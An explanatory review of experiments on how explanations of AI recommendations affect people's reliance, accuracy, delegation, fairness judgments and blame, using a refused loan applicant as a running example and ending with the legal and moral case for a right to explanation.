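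The groups in the word task did not differ significantly in accuracy or sensitivity. But people who saw recommendations needed less evidence than people without AI to say that a theme was present. Benk and Miller call this lower threshold a hidden bias, but people without AI were cautious about saying yes, so needing somewhat less evidence was not necessarily a mistake. People who explored evidence without a recommendation needed about as much evidence as people without AI, with no significant difference between them. Exploring the evidence took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for a plain recommendation.

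### Making people think first

Another approach keeps the recommendation but makes it harder to accept without thinking. Psychologists call such measures cognitive forcing. In medicine, they include checklists and pauses before a diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions with an AI that explained its advice:

- **On demand:** people saw the advice only if they clicked a button.
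- **Update:** people gave their own answer, then saw the advice and could change their mind.
- **Wait:** people saw the advice after 30 seconds.

The 199 participants picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in photographs of meals and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. The simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. The three versions did not differ significantly, so the table combines them.

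| | No AI | Explained advice, shown at once | Explained advice with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced overreliance by 16 percentage points, but when the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than those who had no AI. Forcing also did not improve accuracy across all the meals.

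People rated the versions with forcing as more complex (2.95 out of 5, against 2.64 for advice shown immediately). They also rated them slightly lower for trust (3.72 against 3.91) and for wanting to use the system often (3.62 against 3.78), but these two differences were not statistically significant. The more participants liked and trusted a system, the worse they tended to do when its advice was wrong. A company that chose its design by asking users what they liked might therefore end up with more overreliance.

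Buçinca and colleagues also compared people who generally enjoyed mental effort with people who didn't. When the AI was wrong, forcing helped both groups find the right ingredient. But only those who enjoyed mental effort became significantly better at the whole task, which included choosing the best replacement.

Miller objects that forcing just makes Bluster pause before giving an opinion. People still get no help with any option except the one the AI recommends. Deciding first also doesn't guarantee that they will read the explanation. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), people predicted whether students would drop out of university, then saw an AI's answer and could change theirs. In 44.8% of cases they spent less than five seconds on this second step, and they took about half as long when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed.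 Their accuracy still rose from 65.5% to 72.3%, so many seem to have benefited from the advice without studying the reasons.

More effort may not be enough either. Johnson (2026), in *Raising the Stakes*, had 52 people diagnose an invented bone disease in creatures made of blocks, with unexplained advice from an AI. Some were told that the disease was life-threatening and that they could lose a larger bonus. They took longer to decide but followed wrong advice more often. Vasconcelos and colleagues had found that higher rewards reduced overreliance in mazes, where people could check the answer. Johnson suggests that people found the diagnoses hard to verify and deferred to the AI under pressure. The study was small, but it suggests that making people think longer helps only if they have useful information to consider.

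### Learning how the decisions turned out

People might use explanations better if they could see which ones had accompanied wrong recommendations. A loan officer who learned the outcome of each loan might notice, for example, that the system was often wrong when it relied heavily on how long the applicant had been in their job. Most experiments have given participants no chance to learn such patterns.

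*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the 74 studies collected for *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024). A typical study had 30 tasks and no practice, and only 10 of the 74 told any participants the right answers as they went along. The reanalysis measured, in standard deviations, how much better or worse a person and an AI did together than whichever of them did better alone.

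| Help for the person | Difference from the better of the two alone | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations without feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations with feedback | +0.30 | −0.18 to +0.48 |

People given explanations but no feedback did clearly worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. Those who also got feedback may have done better, but the interval includes zero and the estimate is based on only 24 results. Feedback made no clear difference in studies without explanations.

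The negative figure does not mean that people made worse decisions with explanations than they would have with unexplained advice. None of the studies varied whether participants got feedback, so the studies with feedback may also have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that test feedback directly. Some caution is already warranted, because Marusich and colleagues told all participants after each decision whether they had been right, and explanations still did not improve accuracy.

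Feedback is also hard to provide in lending. It may take years to find out whether a borrower repays, and a loan officer never finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid. The officer could therefore learn to spot bad loans that the system approves, but would rarely learn about good applicants it rejects.

### Knowing when to hand the task over

Explanations may also help people judge their own abilities. Suppose the loan officer has never paid attention to how long applicants have been in their jobs, then learns from an explanation that the system gives this a lot of weight. The officer might become less confident in their own judgment of such cases and leave more of them to the system.

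*Knowing (Not) to Know* describes two experiments on this idea. In the first, 149 German estate agents estimated the prices of flats. For each flat, they chose whether to use their own estimate or delegate to an AI without seeing its answer. Before they started, half of them saw charts of how each fact about a flat generally affected the AI's estimates, along with three examples.

The agents who saw no charts expected to get 54% of prices right to within 10%, but they got only 11%. Those who saw the charts expected 44% and got 14%, and the difference in actual accuracy was not statistically significant. The charts also raised the share of flats that agents delegated from 41% to 54%, and the average error in the final prices fell from about €335,000 to €184,000.

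Part of this gain presumably came from the agents delegating more often to an AI that was much better at the task. But they also made smaller errors on the flats they kept to price themselves, without any sign that the charts had taught them to price flats better. They seem to have become better at choosing which flats to keep. They would have done better still by delegating every flat, since the AI's average error was about €114,000.

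In the second experiment, 200 people who worked in finance or insurance predicted whether borrowers had repaid their loans. The explanations reduced their overconfidence from 11.8 percentage points to 4.2 and raised the share of correct final predictions from 63.2% to 66%. Confidence fell most on the loans that people generally found hard, but also somewhat on those they were good at judging. The change occurred mainly among people who thought the AI's reasoning differed from their own. An explanation of a badly flawed system could therefore make a competent loan officer lose confidence for no good reason.

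In the first experiment, the charts did not help the agents predict the AI's prices. An explanation can apparently help people decide when to use a system without helping them predict its output.

### The case for explaining recommendations

One argument for keeping explained recommendations is that the alternatives can take a lot of time. In Benk and Miller's experiment, people who explored the evidence took about 20 seconds longer per decision than people who saw a plain recommendation. Over 100 loan applications, that would add more than half an hour, and Benk and Miller found no gain in accuracy. Miller accepts that recommendations may be the best way to improve decisions when people make many of them.

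Explanations may also help more than the disappointing averages suggest. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated meta-analysis of recent studies, found that AI help improved people's performance more when it came with an explanation. But it compared studies that may have differed in other ways, so it doesn't show that the explanations caused the larger improvement.

People may not examine the evidence they are shown, either. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) warns that when a model cites sources, physicians may treat the citations as a reason not to check. Miller admits that people who ignore explanations might ignore evidence too, and hopes that more control over what they see will make them more interested.

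Several of these aids also depend on the same methods as ordinary explanations. SHAP produced both Kornowicz's evidence and the charts that helped the estate agents delegate. Miller expects evaluative AI to use feature attributions, contrastive explanations and similar past cases as evidence. Cognitive forcing is of little use if the explanation people finally read is wrong. If faulty records had produced the −1.39 in the loan officer's table, hiding the recommendation would not have protected the officer from the mistake.

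## Do explanations change whether people find a decision fair, and whom they blame?

A loan officer can accept or overrule a system's recommendation, but an applicant who is refused can only form an opinion of the decision and the people behind it, and perhaps object. An explanation might change whether she trusts the lender, whether she thinks the refusal was fair, and whom she blames for it.

### Does explaining a system make people trust it?

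Trust is an attitude, so people can trust a system without relying on it. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined 90 studies published between 2017 and 2024. The average correlation between a system's explainability and people's trust in it was about 0.2 (95% interval 0.17 to 0.22). Squared, this is 0.04, so differences in explainability statistically account for only about 4% of the variation in trust. The paper calls the correlation both "moderate" and "weak", but it is weak by the paper's own scale.

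The narrow interval is for the average correlation, and individual studies varied much more. Based on the paper's estimate of that variation, the true correlation in a new study could plausibly be anywhere from about 0 to 0.4.

The estimate suggests that explainability and trust tend to go together. It doesn't show that adding an explanation will make people trust a system, because people who already trust a system may rate it as easier to understand. The 90 studies also varied widely, and 30 of them used interviews or observation to study trust.

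More trust isn't always better. Atf and Lewis distinguish "trust enforcement", in which a company selects information to make people trust its system, from "trust empowerment", in which people get all the relevant information and decide for themselves whether to trust it. Their estimate covers both, so we can't tell from it how much of the trust was deserved.

Trust can also depend on things that aren't in any explanation of the system, such as who made it. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna in which residents helped design an app that showed them their carbon footprints. The residents appreciated the detailed explanation of how the app calculated the figures, but they trusted it mainly because researchers, rather than a company, had made it.

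### When people get less than they expected

People may care more about an explanation when a decision disappoints them. *How Much Information?* (Kizilcec, 2016) tested this in an online course where students graded one another's essays and an algorithm adjusted the grades to allow for harsh, generous and unreliable graders. The 103 students had also graded their own essays, which showed what they expected. Kizilcec counted them as disappointed if their final grade was more than two points below the grade they had given themselves.

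Each student received one of three amounts of information and then answered four questions about how well they understood the grading, how fair and accurate they thought it was, and how much they trusted their peers to grade fairly. The table shows the average of their answers on a scale from 0 to 6.

| What students saw | Disappointed students | Other students |
|---|---|---|
| The final grade | 3.02 | 4.18 |
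| The grade and how the algorithm had adjusted it | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| The same, plus each peer's grade and the adjustments | 2.77 | 3.89 |

When students saw only their grade, those who were disappointed trusted the grading less than the others. The difference disappeared when students also read about the procedure, but came back when they were shown all the grades behind the result as well. Kizilcec suggests that the extra numbers may have confused the disappointed students or drawn their attention back to the disappointing grade. Students did say they understood the system better when they saw the grade and the procedure than when they saw the underlying grades too.

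The study is too small to establish that a medium amount of information is best, though it is often read that way. Only 30 students saw the most information, and only some of them were disappointed. The medium explanation also differed in content, because it told students that the procedure corrected for bias. This justifies the procedure as well as explaining it, and Kizilcec thinks the justification may have been necessary for the explanation to work. The refused loan applicant might likewise feel better after reading that the lender scores everyone by the same formula, and worse after reading that she fell three points short.

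### A fair result or a fair procedure?

Psychologists who study fairness distinguish distributive justice, which is whether people get what they deserve, from procedural justice, which is whether the process was fair. The refused applicant could accept that the lender's formula was a fair procedure but think she deserved the loan anyway, because she missed both payments while in hospital. Or she could agree that she was a bad risk but object to the lender penalising people for changing jobs.

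Researchers also talk about informational justice, which depends on whether people get an honest and thorough explanation, and interactional justice, which depends on whether they are treated with respect. In studies of human decisions, a good explanation helps people judge the procedure, and people who think the procedure is fair are more likely to accept the outcome. This is one argument for requiring explanations by law.

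*'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018) tested whether the same links hold for decisions by algorithms. In its online experiments, people read about customers and employees who had received an unfavourable decision from a computer. One was Sarah, whose car insurer had refused her its cheapest price. One version of the insurer's explanation described Claire, a similar driver who had an accident the following year. Other versions gave the influence of each fact about Sarah on the decision, the changes that would have got her the cheapest price, or statistics about people like her.

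Among 325 participants, those who thought a process was fair also tended to think the person deserved the outcome (a correlation of 0.69). Understanding the process was less strongly correlated with thinking it was fair (0.40) and with thinking the outcome was deserved (0.36). People's judgments of human decisions follow a similar pattern. We can't conclude from these correlations that understanding a decision makes people think it is fairer, since people may feel they understand a decision because they agree with it.

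The kind of explanation made little difference when each person saw only one kind. It mattered more when 65 people in a second experiment compared all four kinds for the same customer. They judged the process less fair when the explanation described a similar past customer, especially compared with one that listed changes the customer could have made. A refused applicant normally gets one explanation from one lender, so the first result probably better predicts how she would react, though she could compare explanations if she applied to several lenders.

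Binns and colleagues also interviewed 19 people as they read such cases, and many of the interviewees' objections would apply to any explanation. Some objected to judging a person by what other people had done, and one said, "he isn't the same person." Others wanted the system to consider more facts, or disliked having no chance to negotiate. A few doubted that fairness applied to a computer, because it only does what someone tells it to. People were more willing to accept a refusal if the customer could have acted differently, and less willing if the refusal depended on something like gender.

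### Having a say

If people miss the chance to negotiate, giving them some control might do more for perceived fairness than explaining the decision. Lee, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness*, tested both with 71 people, who divided snacks and drinks that they could take home. They worked in 23 groups of two to seven people:

1. Each person gave points to the items they wanted, and an algorithm divided the items.
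2. They saw who got what and rated how fair it was.
3. They read how the algorithm worked, saw a table of everyone's points and rated the result again.
4. They tried out other divisions, discussed them as a group and could change the result. Then they rated it a third time.

The explanations made the result seem fairer to some people and less fair to others. One woman had wondered whether she got so many items because of her gender, until the table showed her that the other person had wanted only certain ones. Others had been happy with their share until they saw that someone else had done much worse. Learning how the algorithm worked also let some people say exactly why they disagreed with it. One participant thought it should have aimed for smaller differences between people.

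The chance to change the result had a more consistent effect. Only 22% of the groups changed the division, but people in all the groups thought it was fair afterwards. Many had found that any change would leave someone worse off. Others valued hearing why people wanted particular snacks, for example to take on a flight. Every group went through the stages in the same order, and the last stage combined control with discussion, so the experiment can't show how much control and discussion each contributed. A friendly group sharing snacks is also very different from a lender deciding on a loan application.

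*Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023) reports a similar result from an experiment in which 267 people read about loan decisions. Explanations improved their ratings of informational fairness, and the chance to contest the decision improved their ratings of procedural fairness. There was no evidence that human oversight of the system affected either rating.

In two experiments, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia's *Having Your Day in Robot Court* found that ordinary people consider proceedings before an AI judge less fair than those before a human one. The gap narrowed when people had a hearing before the AI judge and when its decisions were easier to interpret. Much of the gap seemed to come from a belief that a human judge would be more accurate and consider the case more thoroughly.

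### Can explanations expose an unfair system?

Explanations that made every decision seem fair would be dangerous, because some decisions are unfair. *Explaining Models* (Dodge, Liao and colleagues, 2019) tested whether explanations help people tell fair decisions from unfair ones. The study used records from Broward County, Florida, where judges had received scores from COMPAS, a commercial system that estimates whether defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had reported that the scores often overestimated the risk for Black defendants.

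The researchers trained a simple model on the original records, and it counted being African American against a defendant. They trained another on records they had adjusted to remove most of this bias. Each of 160 online workers saw predictions from one model for six defendants and rated each prediction's fairness from 1 to 7. For two of the six, the original model would have made the opposite prediction if the defendant's race had been different.

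| Explanation | What it showed | Does it depend on the defendant? |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | How strongly each fact counts for or against people | No |
| Demographic | How many people in each category reoffended or did not | Only on the prediction |
| Sensitivity | Changes to the defendant's details that would reverse the prediction | Yes |
| Case-based | How many past defendants with the same details had the predicted outcome | Yes |

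People rated the original model as less fair than the adjusted one, and rated predictions that depended on race as less fair than those that didn't. Explanations specific to a defendant made the second difference clearer. Sensitivity explanations, a kind of counterfactual explanation, seemed to work best because they could show directly that a defendant of another race would have got a different prediction.

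But such a statement lowers people's opinion of a system only if they object to what it describes. A third of the participants thought that using race was fair or had no strong view, and they did not rate the original model as less fair than the adjusted one. The advantage of sensitivity explanations was statistically significant only after the researchers took these opinions into account. People who already approved of using machine learning in such decisions thought predictions were even fairer when they saw general explanations of how the model worked.

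Race was one of the model's inputs in this experiment, so an explanation could mention it. Many unfair systems instead use a proxy, such as a postcode. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) compared the two situations using gender-biased models for decisions about small loans. Explanations helped people detect the bias when gender was an input, but not when the model used a proxy. In both situations, explanations also tended to make people agree more with the biased predictions. Telling people about the bias and the proxy helped them recognise the unfairness and make fairer decisions, but this is possible only after someone has discovered the bias.

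People who suspect bias may still correct the wrong decisions. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024) asked people to judge from a short biography whether someone was a professor or a teacher. Participants saw an AI's recommendation, with the words that had supposedly influenced it highlighted. When those words indicated gender, people thought the AI less fair and overruled it more often than when the words seemed relevant to the job, but their corrections were no more accurate. Gallaga, in *When Should Humans Override AI?*, gives the difference in how often they overruled it as 4.5 percentage points.

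The highlights therefore changed how people felt about the AI without helping them tell its right answers from its wrong ones. But the choice of highlighted words could make the results more or less fair to women and men. Highlighting gendered words led people to reject recommendations that fitted a stereotype. When the highlighted words seemed relevant to the job, people accepted more stereotyped mistakes, such as classifying a female professor as a teacher. A company could make a biased system seem fair by highlighting words that seem relevant, much as Lakkaraju and Bastani made law students trust a discriminatory bail model.

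Explanations might work better if they addressed fairness directly. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) tested this in simulated parole decisions, using explanations based on a chosen standard of fairness. The explanations slightly improved people's decisions but did not significantly reduce their tendency to follow wrong recommendations. Decisions may have improved because people moved towards the standard the explanations used. This is helpful if the standard is a good one, but people disagree about what fairness requires, as participants' views on race in the COMPAS experiment showed.

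### Do people think a machine has reasons?

People usually explain a deliberate human action by giving the person's reasons. In *People's Explanations of Robot Behavior Subtly Reveal Mental State Inferences* (2019), de Graaf and Malle asked people to explain similar behaviour by humans and robots. People used the same kinds of explanation for both, including reasons, but at somewhat different rates. This suggests that an explanation that gives reasons will sound natural even when the system has none. It doesn't prove that people believe robots have wants and beliefs, since talking this way may just be convenient.

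Such an explanation can affect who seems to have made the decision. The lender could describe the same refusal in at least four ways:

| Wording | Who seems to have acted |
|---|---|
| "The system thought you were too risky and decided to refuse you." | The system |
| "You missed two payments." | The applicant |
| "Your score was 7, and applicants need 10." | Nobody |
| "We chose to subtract 3 points for each missed payment because we wanted to avoid losses." | The lender |

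People at the lender chose the inputs, the points and the pass mark, and the system only applied them. The words "thought" and "decided" suggest that the system could have chosen differently. The last wording also gives a reason, but attributes it to people, who can have reasons, so an applicant who reads it knows whose choice to question.

In *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) let 24 people ask whatever they liked about one of two systems before deciding whether an institution should adopt it. One system predicted whether jobseekers would find work, and the other was a wristband that monitored older people's health. The participants came from a job agency and an apartment complex where mainly retired people lived, so such systems could affect them. Those who thought a system was risky asked about the intentions behind it, while those who saw little risk asked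 how it worked. Most explanations developed by XAI researchers answer only questions about how a system works. The answers participants received made them more confident in their decisions, but they still had gaps in their understanding and found it hard to judge how much they understood.

### Whom do people blame?

If explanations can make a machine seem like an agent, they might also lead people to blame the machine instead of its makers. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) reports three studies in which a total of 1,153 people read about AI systems that had harmed someone. Whether the system was explainable made no difference to how much they blamed the system, its designers or its users. They blamed designers and users more when they thought the system unfair or harmful, but this had little or no effect on how much they blamed the system itself, which depended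 mostly on whether they thought it made sense to blame a machine.

These results suggest that explanations don't simply move blame onto machines. Testing whether the four wordings of the refusal change whom people blame would require a separate experiment.

Other research has found that explanations change who people think is responsible, which isn't the same as whom they blame. A storm can be responsible for a flood without having done anything wrong. In Matschak and colleagues' experiment on car prices, people who found the AI more transparent held it more responsible for the decision. The researchers quote Josephson and Josephson's statement that "explanation is an assignment of causal responsibility". By showing what produced a recommendation, an explanation may make the AI look more like the source of the decision. Matschak and colleagues suggest that people then feel less need to justify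 the decision themselves. Their participants were making decisions with an AI's help, so they had some responsibility to shift to the AI, unlike participants in the studies of blame, who only read about someone else's decision.

Explanations can also lead people to place more responsibility on those a decision affects. In the snack experiment, many participants felt more responsible for the result once they saw how their own points had led to it. Twelve of them attributed unsatisfactory results to the participants rather than the algorithm. One said, "if you feel it's unfair, that's your fault." Another thought people had accepted the result because there was no person to blame.

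That may have been reasonable for people who had freely chosen their own points, but it would be much less so for the refused applicant, who had no part in choosing the formula. If the lender tells her only about her missed payments, she may blame herself and never ask why she lost three points for each one.

### What someone needs in order to object

People may be more satisfied with an explanation that doesn't help them object to a decision than with one that does. The kind of explanation they need depends on what they think went wrong.

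| Possible objection | What the applicant needs to know | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The lender used false information. | The facts it used about her, and whether correcting them would change the decision | She missed only one payment. Her score should be 10 − 3 + 3 = 10, which is enough for a loan. |
| The lender made a mistake in applying its rules. | The points for each input and the pass mark | She can add up 10 − 6 + 3 herself and check that it makes 7. |
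| The rules ignore something important. | What the formula leaves out, and who can make an exception | She missed both payments because her bank's website had failed. |
| The rules are unfair. | All the inputs, the lender's justification for them, and how they affect different groups | Points for time in the job may count against women who have recently returned from maternity leave. |

A counterfactual explanation can be very useful for the first objection. If the lender tells her that one fewer missed payment would have been enough, and she knows that its records wrongly include one, she has what she needs to object. If the lender tells her only that an income of $65,000 would have been enough, she may never learn that the records are wrong. A counterfactual explanation doesn't help her with the last objection, because it treats the rules as given. For that objection, she needs a justification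 as well as an explanation, and figures on how other people fared.

Opaque scores make it harder to raise any of these objections. A white paper by SAFE, a financial research institute in Frankfurt, points out that opaque scores also cause problems for lenders, whose staff may be unable to tell whether a score is wrong and should be corrected. Even an employee who wants to help an applicant might then be unable to.

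What people say they want from an explanation only partly overlaps with this list. Schoeffer, Kuehl and Machowski (2022) found in *There Is Not Enough Information* that people wanted explanations to be consistent with one another and with their own expectations, to make clear whether more of something helps or hurts, and to suggest what they could do. An applicant who knows that a higher income always helps could spot a mistake if she was refused a loan and someone identical but poorer got one. Advice on what to do next is also useful, but it helps her meet the lender's rules rather than challenge them. An explanation that fits her expectations may be the least likely to make her look for a mistake.

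Explanations can even discourage people from objecting. Once the groups sharing snacks could see a total score for each person, 11 participants found it hard to go against the scores. In one group, two people wanted to move an item from one to the other, but they left it where it was after a third said the move would greatly lower the giver's score. Seven participants found it hard to say they were unhappy because, going by their points, they should have been satisfied. A low credit score could similarly discourage an applicant who has a good case but can't express it in points.

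### The legal right to an explanation

Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required lenders in the United States to give reasons for refusing credit. In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions, but Wachter and colleagues found no binding right to an explanation in the regulation.

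The EU Court of Justice took a broader view in February 2025, in a case about the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment found that she wasn't creditworthy enough. The court ruled that people in her position have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so a complex formula is not enough. Telling people how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different may meet the requirement, and this is close to a counterfactual explanation.

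The court also ruled that a company can't withhold information just by claiming it is a trade secret. The company must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's. The judges connected the right to an explanation with the right to contest an automated decision, since people can hardly contest a decision they don't understand. An explanation that only reassures the refused applicant would not meet the court's standard, which requires an account of what the company actually did.

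Article 86 of the EU's AI Act is meant to cover some AI-assisted decisions that the regulation's rules on automated decisions do not. It applies to decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk systems, including most systems that assess people's creditworthiness, even if a human makes the final decision. People seriously affected by such a decision can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right was originally due to take effect on August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the main rules on high-risk systems, including those that define which systems count as high-risk. A delay could also postpone the practical use of Article 86.

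### Should there be such a right?

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh defends a moral right to explanation in *The Right to Explanation* (2022). The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People have a strong interest in being able to stand up for themselves when institutions make important decisions about them.
2. To do this beforehand, they need to know the rules, so that they can plan and act accordingly.
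3. To do it afterwards, they need to know how the institution applied the rules to them and what is supposed to justify those rules, so that they can point out mistakes and unfairness.
4. People often can't avoid these institutions and have much less power than they do.
5. Institutions therefore owe people explanations, as long as providing them doesn't cost others too much.

This argument does not depend on explanations making people trust a system or think it fair. An explanation that makes the refused applicant angry could still serve her interest if her anger is justified. Under this argument, people also need a justification alongside the explanation, because someone who knows only how a rule works can't judge the reasons for having it.

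A serious objection is that most people can't make much use of explanations, so a right to them may offer little protection. The legal scholars Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale argued in 2017 that a right to an explanation is "probably not the remedy you are looking for". They worried that it relies on individuals, who have little time or expertise, to police powerful organisations. They had more hope for measures such as assessing a system's effects before anyone uses it. The experiments partly support this objection, since explanations did not help people notice bias that worked through a proxy. An applicant can't tell from her own refusal whether the system treats women and men differently, but an auditor could check by comparing thousands of decisions.

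But audits and explanations protect people against different mistakes. An auditor could find that the lender's formula treats women unfairly, but probably couldn't know that this applicant had missed one payment, not two. The applicant would notice the error at once if someone told her what the lender had on record.
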